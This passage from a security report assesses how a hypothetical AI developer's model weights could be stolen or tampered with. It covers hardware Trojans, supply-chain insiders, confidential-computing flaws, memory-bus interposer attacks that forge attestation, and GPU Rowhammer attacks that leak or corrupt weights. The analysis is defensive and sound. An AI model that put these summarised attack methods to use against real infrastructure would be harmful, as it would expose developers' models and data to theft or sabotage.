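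The number of tests depends on what Tarn wants to know. If the true joint miss rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no joint misses in 100 tests would be 0.6%, so a clean result would be strong evidence against serious overlap. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than 0.1%, Tarn would need about 3,000 tests without a joint miss. Testers could run that many on software, but probably not on chips with hidden circuits, because someone would have to manufacture the chips first. The testers would also have to adapt their attacks to what they learned about the controls, since a fixed set of old attacks would make the layers look more independent than they are.

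The most useful data for the supplier sum would be incident records showing whether one break-in reached several suppliers and what those suppliers had in common. Companies could start with simpler information, such as which of their suppliers use the same foundry, signing service or remote support firm. Experts told RAND that most state attacks stay secret, and if they are right, any such record will underrepresent those attacks. Until better figures exist, a developer that claims a very low risk because it has many layers should have to explain what those layers have in common.

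## Can a buyer know that a chip is the one that was designed?

Several of Tarn's controls depend on the accelerator's circuits working as the designer intended, and Tarn can't check those circuits by itself. It would have to compare a delivered chip with the design, which the chip company keeps secret. The chip company can make the comparison, but only for a small share of its chips, because the most thorough inspection destroys the chip. Tarn can get some evidence that its chips are genuine, but most of it has to come from the companies that made them.

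### Trojans, fakes, flaws and swapped parts

*A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) divides a hardware attack into a trigger and a payload. The trigger responds to a rare event, such as an unusual sequence of instructions. The payload then does the harm, such as switching off a permission check or copying a key. A rare trigger keeps a Trojan from going off during testing, but more complicated triggers usually take more circuitry, which is easier to find by looking at the chip or measuring its power use. Some Trojans have no trigger and run all the time.

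Tarn could confuse a Trojan with a counterfeit, an accidental flaw or a swapped part. People usually make counterfeits for money. Thubron's *Repair shop discovers near-perfect fake RTX 4090* describes a consumer graphics card on which someone had apparently wiped and re-marked the memory chips and main processor. The processor seemed to come from an older model, and an experienced technician missed the fraud at first. Tom's Hardware's *Buyer pays $350 for broken RTX 4090 project* describes a card with a dummy processor soldered to the board. Neither card worked, so a data centre would notice the problem as soon as it tested its machines. Osborne's *AI's hidden attack surface* (2026) reports that counterfeit chips are also entering global distribution channels.

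An attacker may exploit a flaw that got into a chip by accident. Osborne describes work at the University of Toronto in which flipping one bit in a GPU's memory cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. The manufacturer has good reason to look for accidental flaws like this, but someone who planted a Trojan may be on the team that checks the chip.

A swapped part is a component that someone substitutes for the original after it leaves the factory, so a buyer can receive one even if the designer and the foundry are both honest. States have intercepted equipment on its way to customers to tamper with it.

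A performance test will expose most counterfeits. A secret key inside the original chip can expose a swap, because the replacement shouldn't have the key. Neither check helps much against a Trojan inserted at the foundry, since the chip performs normally and holds a genuine key.

### Who could change the chip before delivery

The table gives a rough idea of what someone could do at each stage if everyone at the other stages were honest.

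| Stage | What an insider or a state could change | Who would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Add a hidden circuit, weaken a permission check, or tamper with design software or a licensed circuit block | Possibly one engineer, if reviewers miss the change |
| Fabrication | Exchange or add circuit elements in the layout file, or alter the manufacturing process | One person with access to the files for a simple exchange; probably several for a change to the process |
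| Packaging and testing | Substitute a part in the package, pass chips that failed, or copy identity keys | One or two people with the right equipment, and whoever made the substitute part |
| Shipping | Replace or add a part, or swap a whole board | One person who can open the crate, and whoever made the part |

Most of these numbers are estimates, but the figure of one person at fabrication is well supported. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that one person with access to the layout files could swap circuit elements, and the factory would then reproduce the change in its normal process. That person could be a foundry employee or a hacker who had broken into the system where customers submit their files. A state could involve far more people, but each additional person might reveal the operation.

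Insiders at different stages could also work together. The NIST white paper *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025) rates how serious this would be on a scale from 0 to 10. A conspiracy of the designer, the manufacturer and the integrator (who combines the company's own circuits with ones from outside) gets a 10. The rating falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. The scale only ranks the threats, so an 8 isn't twice as bad as a 4.

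Rekhi and colleagues consider designers more dangerous than manufacturers because designers know the design well enough to choose a trigger that almost never occurs. They also argue that manufacturers have to add hardware that inspectors might find. This second argument doesn't hold for every Trojan, because someone at the foundry can swap one circuit element for another without adding any. It is more convincing for Trojans with complicated triggers.

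They also conclude that a Trojan can get into a chip only before packaging. This seems right for a single piece of silicon, but an accelerator's package contains memory chips as well as the processor, so someone at the packaging factory could put an altered part beside an unaltered one. Rekhi and colleagues single out testing as a critical stage because a corrupt tester could let any number of altered chips through.

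### What researchers have built

Chip makers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) extends 2013 work in which the same researchers changed the dopants in a chip's existing transistors. The wiring stays the same, so ordinary images of it look normal. Threatpost's *Researchers develop undetectable hardware trojans* reports that the researchers tried this on the design of the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Computers use such generators to make encryption keys, so an attacker who got a weakened generator into production might be able to guess the keys.

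*Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that an electron microscope could detect the change after all, because it could distinguish the dopants. The paper demonstrated this on a chip that used the same principle to hide its design from copiers. Inspectors have to photograph a deeper layer, which can take up to 16 times as many images as a layer of wiring. Yang and colleagues add that it is hard to give a dopant Trojan a sophisticated trigger, so ordinary testing is more likely to find it.

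Yang and colleagues' own Trojan, A2, had a much better trigger. They added a component the size of a single logic gate to empty space in a finished layout. It contained a capacitor that gained a little charge whenever a certain wire switched, and slowly leaked it. Normal software rarely switched the wire often enough to fill the capacitor, but a specially written program could fill it and gain full control of the processor.

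They had the altered processor manufactured, and the attack worked on the real chips. A varied set of ordinary programs did not trigger it. The attacker would need access to the layout at the foundry and, later, a way to run a program on the chip. On Tarn's machines, a malicious Python package could run that program. Comparing detailed images of the chip with its layout might have revealed the extra gate.

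*Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a Trojan that steals weights from a device with both an AI accelerator and Wi-Fi, such as a smart camera. Each Wi-Fi transmission starts with a short signal that helps the receiver synchronise. The Trojan alters this signal very slightly so that it carries one byte of the weights, and the intended receiver works as well as before. Anyone with a suitable radio within range, typically 30 to 50 metres indoors, can collect the bytes.

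They tested the channel with two programmable radio boards, one acting as the victim and the other as the thief. The Trojan increased the circuitry in use on the victim's board by about 1%. They calculated that a busy connection would leak about 3,105 bytes per second, which gives these times:

| Model | What it does | Size | Time to leak one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, compressed | Recognises handwritten digits | 61 kilobytes | 20 seconds |
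| LeNet-5 | Recognises handwritten digits | 247 kilobytes | 79 seconds |
| YOLO11n | Finds objects in images | 10.5 megabytes | 56 minutes |
| Gesture model | Recognises hand and arm movements | 17 megabytes | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| MobileNetV3-Large | Classifies photographs | 22 megabytes | 1 hour 58 minutes |

With a strong signal, one transmission copied every model without losing accuracy. With a signal just good enough for reliable Wi-Fi, about seven bits in 10,000 arrived wrong, and every copy except the compressed LeNet-5 was much less accurate. Collecting nine copies and taking the most common value of each bit would fix this, but would take nearly 18 hours for the largest model.

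The victim's board had no room for an AI accelerator, so Barbaza and colleagues supplied the weights from outside. They therefore tested the hidden channel but not the part of the Trojan that would read an accelerator's memory. They also assumed that the thief already knew the model's architecture.

This attack poses little threat to Tarn, because at 3,105 bytes per second, Tarn's 2 terabytes of weights would take about 20 years to leak. Many altered chips could each send a different part of the model, but they would have to share the same airwaves. Data centre accelerators also don't normally have Wi-Fi transmitters. A Trojan in one of Tarn's chips would probably have to send the weights through the data centre's network, where the limits on outgoing data described in the previous section would slow it down.

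The attack is a more realistic worry for companies that put small, valuable models in cameras or cars. If the designer adds the Trojan, a reviewer with the circuit description could find it by tracing where the weights can travel, since nothing should connect them to the Wi-Fi signal. If the foundry adds it, this review will miss it because the Trojan won't appear in the circuit description.

### What each check can see

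An inspector can only find differences between the chip and something they already trust. The chip company usually has what it needs for that comparison, but Tarn usually doesn't.

| Check | What it can find | What it needs for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Verification before fabrication | Harmful or missing logic in the design | The circuit description and a statement of what it should do |
| Imaging | Added, missing or exchanged circuit elements | The layout, or trusted images of each type of element |
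| Side-channel comparison | Unusual power use, timing, heat or radio emissions | A trusted chip or an accurate model of one |
| Electrical tests | Wrong outputs for the inputs that testers try | The right outputs, and ideally a detailed circuit model for choosing inputs |

Before a chip is fabricated, experts can verify its design by reading the circuit description, simulating it and proving statements about how it behaves. This takes a lot of their time. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) surveys efforts to speed up the work with language models, which can help list assets, suggest threats, write tests and propose repairs.

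Hasan and colleagues tried an automated workflow on one module of NVDLA, an accelerator design that NVIDIA has made public. The module receives configuration requests and passes them to other parts of the accelerator. In simulation, it forwarded 30 of 31 requests without checking whether the sender had permission. The other request went to an unused address. They don't claim that NVDLA products are vulnerable, because the rest of the chip may do the checking.

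This is useful for engineers who want to build NVDLA into a larger chip. It is weaker evidence that language models can find Trojans, since nobody had tried to hide the missing check. According to the survey, the models can also make things up, so engineers still have to confirm the output by simulation or proof. However good the models become, checking a design before fabrication can't reveal changes the foundry makes afterwards.

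Designers can try to give the foundry fewer opportunities to insert a Trojan, for example by filling the empty spaces that A2 used. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest on layouts for a 7-nanometre process. Four teams totalling 23 chip designers tried to secure the layouts, while three experts tried to insert Trojans. Even the highly optimised layouts had some weaknesses that the attackers could exploit.

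Imaging is the most direct check on the foundry. Technicians remove part of the chip, photograph what is left with an electron microscope, and use software to compare the images with the designed layout. Dorschel and colleagues tested their software on images that earlier researchers had published of four chips, made with processes from 90 down to 28 nanometres. It found every change those researchers had planted in the chips, but raised many false alarms on one of them.

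They then looked for cells (the standard building blocks of a circuit) that do different jobs but look the same in the images. They found five such pairs in the 28-nanometre chip and one each in the 90- and 40-nanometre chips. In most pairs, the two cells did opposite jobs. For example, one might pass a signal on unchanged while the other reversed it.

To show what an attacker could do with these cells, Dorschel and colleagues altered the layout of a small open-source processor called Ibex. In the 28-nanometre version, swapping two cells was enough to make the processor treat every program as fully privileged. They simulated the original design but didn't have the altered chip made. Their Trojan had no trigger, so the first ordinary program that tried to do something forbidden would expose it. Hiding it better would take many more swaps.

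Dorschel and colleagues expect lookalike cells to be more common in more advanced processes, though their prediction is based on only four chips. This would affect the leading AI accelerators, which use processes much finer than 28 nanometres. Some specialised microscopy can distinguish cells that look the same in ordinary images, but using it on a whole chip would be expensive.

A designer can avoid the problem with much less overhead by not using the lookalike cells. In the 28-nanometre design, excluding nine types of cell increased area, delay and power by less than 0.05% each. An attacker could still insert one of those cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced.

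Side-channel comparison leaves the chip intact. Yang and colleagues say it works well against large Trojans in simple circuits, but one extra gate has too little effect to stand out from the normal differences between chips. Testers also need a chip they know to be clean, and in slides for a talk, Becker (2013) asks how they would get one. A company could destroy a few chips by imaging them to check that they are clean, then use others from the same batch for comparison. But if the imaging missed a Trojan, the side-channel comparison would probably miss it too.

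Electrical tests are cheap, and manufacturers already use them on every chip to find ordinary faults, but they easily miss a Trojan with a rare trigger. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit value, a tester trying a billion values a second would need nearly 600 years to try them all. Some designers add circuits to detect tampering, but *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) explains that whoever alters the chip during manufacturing can alter those circuits too.

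### How many chips would Tarn have to destroy?

Suppose an attacker has altered 10 of Tarn's 100,000 accelerators, and Tarn sends 1,000 of them, chosen at random, for destructive inspection. If the inspection always recognises an altered chip, the chance of catching at least one is roughly:

1 − (1 − share inspected)^(number altered) = 1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 10%

At an invented price of $30,000 each, Tarn would have destroyed $30 million worth of accelerators and still had a 90% chance of missing the attack. To have a 95% chance of detecting it, Tarn would have to destroy about 26,000 accelerators, worth $780 million. Sampling works far better when the attacker has altered more chips. If 1,000 of the 100,000 were altered, inspecting 300 would give Tarn about a 95% chance of finding one.

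Tarn should choose which chips to inspect itself, after they arrive. If the supplier knew the selection in advance, a corrupt employee could make sure those chips were clean. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) proposes combining destructive imaging with "cut-and-choose", a method in which the buyer examines some items to gain confidence in the rest. X-ray imaging might eventually let companies check every chip without destroying any, but Dorschel and colleagues say it currently either needs a particle accelerator or can't show enough detail.

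Ten altered chips may also be of limited use to a thief, although a saboteur might need only one. If Tarn spreads its weights evenly over a system of 72 GPUs, each GPU holds about 28 gigabytes. Ten altered chips would hold at most 14% of the model at any one time, but they might receive other parts as Tarn moved jobs around.

The calculation is different if the attacker changes the mask, the master pattern that a foundry uses to print chips. Every chip from that mask then carries the Trojan, so Tarn needs to inspect only one, provided the inspection can recognise the change. If the attacker swaps two cells that look identical, inspecting all 100,000 chips in the same way won't help. Changing the mask is also riskier for the attacker, because other customers get the same chips and any of them might discover the Trojan. Making a separate mask for Tarn's order would avoid this, but it would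 be expensive and more people at the foundry would probably find out.

### How likely is a Trojan?

Becker and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody had reported a hardware Trojan in practice. The later demonstrations described here don't show whether anyone has put one in a data centre accelerator. A2 was put in a small processor, Ibex existed only as a layout, and the wireless attack used radio boards. HAMLOCK, which splits its attack between model and chip, excluded GPUs.

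Trojans in accelerators are probably rare. The attacker has to act long before Tarn's model exists, and a foundry that customers caught tampering might lose much of its business. Most attackers can also use easier methods, such as a stolen password or a fake software package, which they can fix quickly if something goes wrong.

The lack of known cases is weaker evidence that Trojans are rare than it may seem, because Trojans are hard to find. If ten shipped chips had contained Trojans, and each Trojan had an independent 5% chance of becoming public, the chance that none would have become public is 0.95^10, or about 60%. These numbers are invented, but they show that anyone claiming that Trojans are rare needs evidence of how many chips have been inspected, and how well.

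A Trojan seems worth worrying about mainly if Tarn expects a state to spend years trying to get at its model. Even then, the state would probably find a small change that gave its programs extra privileges more useful than a circuit designed to send out all the weights.

### The Supermicro dispute

The most famous claim about tampered servers appeared in October 2018, when Bloomberg Businessweek published *The Big Hack*. It said that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to circuit boards for servers sold by Supermicro, an American company, to give themselves a hidden way into the machines. According to the article, they did this at subcontractors' factories in China, and the servers reached nearly 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon.

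Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's report in unusual detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials. Supermicro then hired an outside firm to examine its boards, and announced in December 2018 that the firm had found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting, which relied on anonymous sources, and in 2021 published a longer article with further claims, which Supermicro also rejected.

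The claim should have been easier to prove than a Trojan inside a chip, because an extra component on a board is large enough to photograph and an inspector could compare the board with its design or with an X-ray of a clean one. Neither article came with an altered board that outside experts could examine. The reports may contain some truth, since governments and companies can have reasons to keep such a discovery quiet. But without a board or an independent technical report, Tarn shouldn't count the story as a confirmed attack. The method is plausible, and comparing a sample of newly arrived boards with the design would be a cheap precaution.

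### Would a trusted foundry help?

Some governments respond to these risks by using trusted foundries, whose owners, staff and procedures they have vetted. For Tarn, the main benefits of a trusted foundry would be that fewer people with bad intentions would get near the layout files and that a foreign government would find it harder to order the factory to cooperate. Since one person can swap cells in a layout, good vetting and strict control of the files could prevent attacks that imaging might miss.

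A trusted foundry protects only the fabrication stage. If someone has put a Trojan in the design, even an honest foundry will reproduce it. Rekhi and colleagues rate the designer as the bigger threat, so a buyer who worries only about the foundry may be guarding against the smaller threat. Vetting also can't guarantee that nobody will accept a bribe later.

The chip can also pass through less trustworthy hands after it leaves the foundry. FedTech's *How Government Can Assure Supply Chain Integrity* (2026) argues that secure fabrication isn't enough unless buyers can trace every component, wafer and package from design to deployment. FedTech is a magazine run by CDW, which sells technology to government agencies, so it has an interest in agencies paying more for traceable products. The argument is still correct, because a chip from a domestic foundry could travel abroad for packaging, where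 someone could copy its identity key or substitute a memory chip.

Tarn might not have a trusted foundry to choose either. Very few factories can make leading accelerators, and an order for 100,000 won't persuade a chip company to move production. Tarn has a better chance of getting the company to follow the precautions that Dorschel and colleagues recommend. These start with authenticated layout files, strict access controls, a record of every change and a ban on lookalike cells. Routine electrical tests follow, with imaging for chips that need high assurance. Tarn could ask for the inspection results on samples it picks from its own order.

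*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft of a standard for RAND's highest security level, calls for similar checks on delivered parts, including physical inspection and tests for counterfeits and tampering. It follows NIST's existing guidance for the hardware supply chain in general. It also advises organisations to approach accelerator vendors while the chips are still being designed, because hardware security features take years to develop. Lookalike cells also need to be addressed during design, because a designer can leave them out at almost no cost before the layout is finished but can't remove them from the accelerators that Tarn has already bought.

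## Can the operator of the data centre be left untrusted?

Even if every accelerator matches its design, Tarn has to run them in a building that another company controls. Tarn can sign contracts and ask for background checks, but confidential computing is supposed to offer stronger protection by preventing the operator from reading the weights. With regular fixes, it has worked reasonably well against administrators who attack through software, but badly against people with physical access to the server's memory.

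### Who can get near a running model

The table assumes that Tarn uses no confidential computing.

| Party | Access they start with | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud administrators | Control of the host's operating system and hypervisor (the program that divides a computer into virtual machines) | Read the weights in memory, or change them |
| Maintenance contractors | Open servers, spare parts and often a service login | Record traffic inside a server, keep a drive or fit an altered part |
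| Tenants on the same machine | Permission to run their own code there | Break through the isolation between customers |
| Tenants elsewhere in the building | A badge and a nearby rack | Plant a listening device, or try to get into Tarn's cage |
| Firmware makers | Code that runs before the operating system | Read or change whatever their device handles |
| Makers of management systems | Remote control of power, start-up and updates | Load altered firmware onto many servers at once |
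| Cooling and building firms | Regular visits and an account on the building's network | Shut machines down, or use their access to get closer |

Many servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff restart or update the server remotely, even when the main processor is off. An intruder who takes over this controller can do much of what a technician could do in person.

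### How an accelerator keeps its host out

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that this kind of hardware separates three roles: one company runs the chip, another secures it, and the customer controls the data. NVIDIA publishes only an outline of how its version works, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced it together from patents, open-source drivers and experiments on an H100 GPU. For Tarn's weights, the process would go roughly like this:

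1. **Root of trust.** The factory burns a unique secret key into each GPU. When the GPU starts, permanent code inside it checks NVIDIA's signature on the first piece of firmware, which then checks the next. Some boards have an extra chip from another company, Microchip, that also checks the early firmware.
2. **A protected virtual machine.** The server's main processor creates a virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that the host never receives. NVIDIA's protection can't work without this, because the virtual machine holds the weights before the GPU does and also controls the GPU.
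3. **Session keys and a firewall.** The GPU and its driver agree on a secret and derive 44 keys from it, for different channels and directions. The GPU also closes most of the host's usual routes into it. Gu and colleagues tried to read about 4.2 million control locations from the host. Before the firewall came on, 7.94% returned a value; afterwards, 0.02% did.
4. **Attestation.** The GPU signs a report on its firmware and settings. Tarn checks that the signature leads back to NVIDIA, that NVIDIA has not withdrawn the certificates, and that the measurements match NVIDIA's published list. The main processor supplies a similar report about the virtual machine.
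5. **Key release.** The weights arrive encrypted. Tarn's own key server sends the decryption key only if both reports pass.
6. **Encrypted transfer.** The virtual machine encrypts the weights with a session key and leaves them in ordinary memory, where the GPU collects and decrypts them. A counter changes with every message, so the host can't replay an old one.
7. **Computation in isolated memory.** The GPU does its arithmetic on readable weights in a region of its memory that the host can't open. It can later wipe that region and delete the keys.

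Gu and colleagues explain that the GPU needs code and data in plain form in its memory, so the weights are not encrypted there. To protect them, Tarn depends on the firewall and on how hard it is to tap connections inside the chip's package. People sometimes describe the weights as encrypted from start to finish despite this, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes GPU memory as encrypted too.

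The protection also slows the machine down. Asad and Grunseid compared eight B200 GPUs with the protection on and off, and found that a well-configured system lost 1–3% of its speed when answering requests. Unsuitable software settings raised the loss to 30–40%. Training slowed by 10–13%, because the GPUs had to encrypt everything they sent each other. For Tarn, that would be like losing 10,000 to 13,000 of its 100,000 accelerators.

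The overhead for Tarn could be higher. The eight GPUs have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory, so Tarn's 2 terabytes wouldn't fit without shrinking, and the study did not measure traffic between servers. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if the overhead looks low. They assumed the security works and measured only the overhead.

### Who leaves the trusted set, and who joins it

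If everything works as designed, Tarn no longer has to trust the operator's administrators, the host's operating system, the hypervisor or the other tenants to keep the weights secret. It still has to trust them to keep the machine running, because the technology doesn't protect availability.

In exchange, Tarn relies more on the chip makers. It already needed NVIDIA to design its chips honestly. Now it also needs NVIDIA to guard its signing keys, run its certificate services properly and publish the right measurements. Anyone who stole the right NVIDIA keys could certify a fake GPU or sign altered firmware for a real one. Tarn also has to trust the maker of the main processor, whoever put the secret keys into the chips at the factory and, on some boards, Microchip.

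The GPU's dependence on the main processor is a particular problem. Thiergart and colleagues point out that even on Blackwell, the generation after the H100, memory isolation and code verification depend on the processor's protection, so an attacker who breaks that protection can also defeat the GPU's. They cite Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator controls its own memory and doesn't have to trust the processor.

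Tarn must also trust everything it runs inside the virtual machine. A malicious Python package that Tarn installed could read the weights as easily as before, and attestation would not detect it, because the machine would be running the software Tarn had chosen. Restricting the machine to approved code helps, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker might combine several approved operations to get data out.

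Gu and colleagues found some smaller leaks. The driver and GPU encrypted the contents of their commands but left some surrounding information readable, which would let a hostile host follow the commands' progress and perhaps reorder or repeat them. The host could also get some idea of a large transfer's size from how long it took. None of these leaks revealed any weights. But Gu and colleagues couldn't assess the route that ordinary GPU programs use, because NVIDIA keeps the software for it closed.

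Researchers have had more success against the main processors. A timeline on Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, a 2023 software-only attack on AMD's protection; TDXdown and Heckler, two 2024 attacks on Intel's; and HyperTheft, which extracted model weights by observing encrypted data. Makers can often block software attacks with updates, and Tarn's key server can refuse machines that don't have them, so Tarn can manage this kind of failure if it hears about it in time.

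### Attacks through the memory bus

A processor exchanges data with its memory chips over a set of wires called the memory bus. In 2025, several research teams attacked confidential computing by fitting an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and the memory chips and can read or alter the signals.

KU Leuven announced one of these attacks, Battering RAM, which its researchers developed with the University of Birmingham. Its predecessor, BadRAM, used equipment that cost $10, according to SecurityWeek, and Intel and AMD had released software fixes for it. A post on an Ethereum research forum, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, gives the cost and timing of a second attack, WireTap. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, which works on newer memory.

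| Attack | Access and cost | What the researchers gained | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | The server's motherboard; under €50 | Access to memory that Intel's and AMD's protections should have kept private | Intel called it out of scope and recommended an integrity setting on newer processors |
| WireTap (September 2025) | A server with older DDR4 memory; under $1,000 and under 45 minutes | A key for forging Intel attestation reports | Intel called it out of scope |
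| TEE.fail (October 2025) | A server with DDR5 memory; under $1,000 | Attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, and signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine | Intel called it out of scope; neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix |

Earlier work put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues say a hobbyist could build theirs from second-hand parts. It would fit the budget of RAND's lowest grade of attacker, but the attacker would also have to get to an open server, which is much harder to do for $1,000.

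WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the way these processors encrypt memory. The same data stored in the same place always produces the same encrypted result, so an observer can learn over time which results stand for which data without the key. Chuang and colleagues used this to recover the key that a processor uses to prove it is genuine.

With that key, they also got past NVIDIA's attestation. They forged the processor's report, borrowed a genuine GPU report from another computer, and passed the check while running the work without protection. They did not read a GPU's memory or steal NVIDIA's keys, but Tarn's key server would still accept both reports and send the decryption key to an unprotected machine, where the operator could copy the weights.

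The stolen key can sign reports for software running on any processor, so a dishonest operator needs to open only one server, which could be far from Tarn's racks. Tarn can limit this risk by listing the exact processors that may receive its keys. Chuang and colleagues say that some affected services are introducing such lists, along with checks that a machine is in a known cloud. A location check helps against a stranger with a server at home, but it doesn't protect Tarn from the cloud company's technicians.

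All three attacks were on Intel or AMD processors. The 72-GPU systems in Tarn's data centre use NVIDIA's own processors, so the results may not apply to them. Tarn would need to ask how those processors encrypt memory, and what kind of processor its cloud provider uses for the copies that answer customers.

### Why vendors exclude physical attack

The exclusion is partly an engineering compromise. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel's earlier design for personal computers encrypted memory more safely but supported only 512 megabytes of it. Servers needed up to a terabyte, so Intel gave up some protection to support that much. Intel says it stated in 2021 that its server encryption offers limited secrecy against people with physical access and doesn't stop them from altering data or replaying old data. It did not plan to list Battering RAM or WireTap in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.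 Its announcement on the third attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats that such attacks are out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel believes an update can't fix the encryption in existing processors, and SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue mitigations.

Vendors exclude only some physical attacks from their threat models. NVIDIA assumes that someone may listen to the link between the processor and the GPU, so it encrypts that link. Opening the GPU's package to probe its memory is out of scope, because it takes a laboratory and often destroys the chip. The memory bus is the troublesome case, because tapping it takes neither a laboratory nor much money.

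Products built on these processors tend to inherit the exclusion. *PAL\*M* (2026), a proposed way for a machine to prove facts about the model it runs, treats memory interposers and swapped GPUs as out of scope.

The exclusion makes sense for a company that fears hackers and trusts its cloud provider's guards. It makes much less sense for Tarn, which bought the technology mainly to avoid trusting the operator. Intel advises customers to understand how well a platform is physically protected. In leased space, the operator provides that protection, so Tarn still has to trust the operator's guards, even if it doesn't have to trust the administrators.

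I think that is still worth something.

An administrator can act from home and delete the log, whereas a technician with an interposer has to go to a particular rack, probably switch off a server, and open it. If Tarn owns the machines and rents only the floor space, it can fit its own locks, seals and cameras, and its key server can refuse keys to any machine that has unexpectedly lost power until somebody has inspected it. If Tarn rents the machines as well, the provider's technicians have legitimate reasons to take servers away, and Tarn may never see the machines. KU Leuven names maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible routes for Battering RAM.

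### When another tenant breaks out

Other customers may not need physical access to the hardware to attack it. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) attacked a GPU with Rowhammer, in which a program reads rows of memory so often that bits in a neighbouring row flip. They used the flips to corrupt the tables that control which program can reach which memory. A program with no special permissions could then read and change everything in the GPU's memory.

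They leaked cryptographic keys and the weights of a language model. By altering a single instruction in a widely used NVIDIA library, they cut image models' accuracy from as high as 80% to zero. They also took full control of the host computer, even with the IOMMU (hardware that limits which parts of the computer's memory a device can reach) switched on. Two related attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, came out at about the same time. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* reports that both attacks need the IOMMU to be off, which is a common default.

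The test used an RTX A6000, a workstation card that some clouds also rent out, with its error correction turned off. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that offered such cards with error correction off by default, since turning it on can reduce speed by up to 10% and available memory by up to 6%. Error correction would probably have blocked the attack, although Rowhammer attacks have bypassed it on some ordinary computer memory. Large accelerators like Tarn's use a different type of memory, on which nobody had demonstrated Rowhammer when the paper appeared.

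NVIDIA replied that it might update its security notice, and Google paid a $600 reward. According to heise's *GPUBreach*, Google sometimes pays $43,000 for a serious flaw in Chrome.

Tenants can also break out of their isolation through software flaws. Clouds often separate customers with containers, which are lighter than virtual machines because they share one operating system. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in the NVIDIA software that gives containers access to GPUs. Anyone who could run their own container on an affected server could take over the whole machine, including other customers' work. NVIDIA released a fix, and giving each customer a separate virtual machine would have contained the damage.

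A developer as large as Tarn can refuse to share machines, which removes the hostile tenant but leaves other routes into the GPU's memory. Lin and colleagues' attack needs only a program running on the card, so a malicious package among Tarn's own software could have carried it out on a vulnerable card.

### Tampering through server components

In October 2026 the security firm Eclypsium published *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure*, which argues that attackers could sabotage a model by tampering with the machine it runs on. Geller (2026) reports in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* that attackers could go through firmware, memory controllers or management processors, among other routes, and that the host computer is the easiest target. In Eclypsium's example, a small change to a running model makes it more likely to write insecure code, perhaps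 by choosing an unsafe package.

Some of this is well supported. Lin and colleagues changed a model's behaviour on a running GPU without touching the stored file, so a signature check on that file would have passed. But their changes wrecked the model's accuracy, which users would notice quickly. To produce Eclypsium's subtle bias, an attacker would have to find changes that affect only one behaviour, then make them on every server that runs the model. The changes would disappear each time Tarn reloaded the weights from a clean file, unless something in the firmware put them back.

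Confidential computing closes several of these routes. NVIDIA's threat model includes an attacker who controls the management processor, the host's operating system and its start-up firmware. The protection is weaker when the firmware inside the trust boundary has a flaw. Attestation shows that the GPU started with approved firmware, but it wouldn't necessarily reveal that someone later exploited the flaw.

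Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the argument. Its *Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* (2026) advertises a product that compares a server's firmware with a database of more than 15 million known good versions. This check would help Tarn find altered firmware after a repair, but not firmware that the maker had compromised and signed, because the database could list that version as good.

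### A rival under the same roof

Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, argue that the threat from American and Chinese companies sharing data centres has been neglected. In these colocation sites, companies rent space for their own servers and share the building's power, cooling and network connections. Shah and Feldman say an attacker could simply walk into such a site and plant a spying device or alter hardware.

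Cheap interposers make this argument stronger than it would have been a few years ago. But "walk in" makes the attack sound too easy. A tenant's badge normally opens only the building and the tenant's own cage, so an attacker would still have to get into Tarn's cage. A device on the other side of the wall is easier to place but would capture much less. Researchers have picked up useful radio emissions from GPUs, but recovering part of a small model that way is very different from collecting 2 terabytes from thousands of machines.

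There seems to be no confirmed public case of a tenant stealing weights from a neighbour's servers. Shah and Feldman open with a Chinese-owned facility near a missile base in Wyoming, which US officials shut down in 2024 over surveillance fears. The case shows the government takes proximity seriously, but officials were worried about the base, which did not share a building with the facility.

As with hardware Trojans, the lack of a known case is only modest evidence that the threat is small, especially as KU Leuven says its attack leaves no trace. Data centres could provide better evidence by publishing how often tenants enter the wrong cage, whether anyone checks for unexplained hardware, and how often inspectors find it. In the meantime, a separate locked room would cost Tarn little compared with the accelerators inside it.

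### What would count as a convincing test

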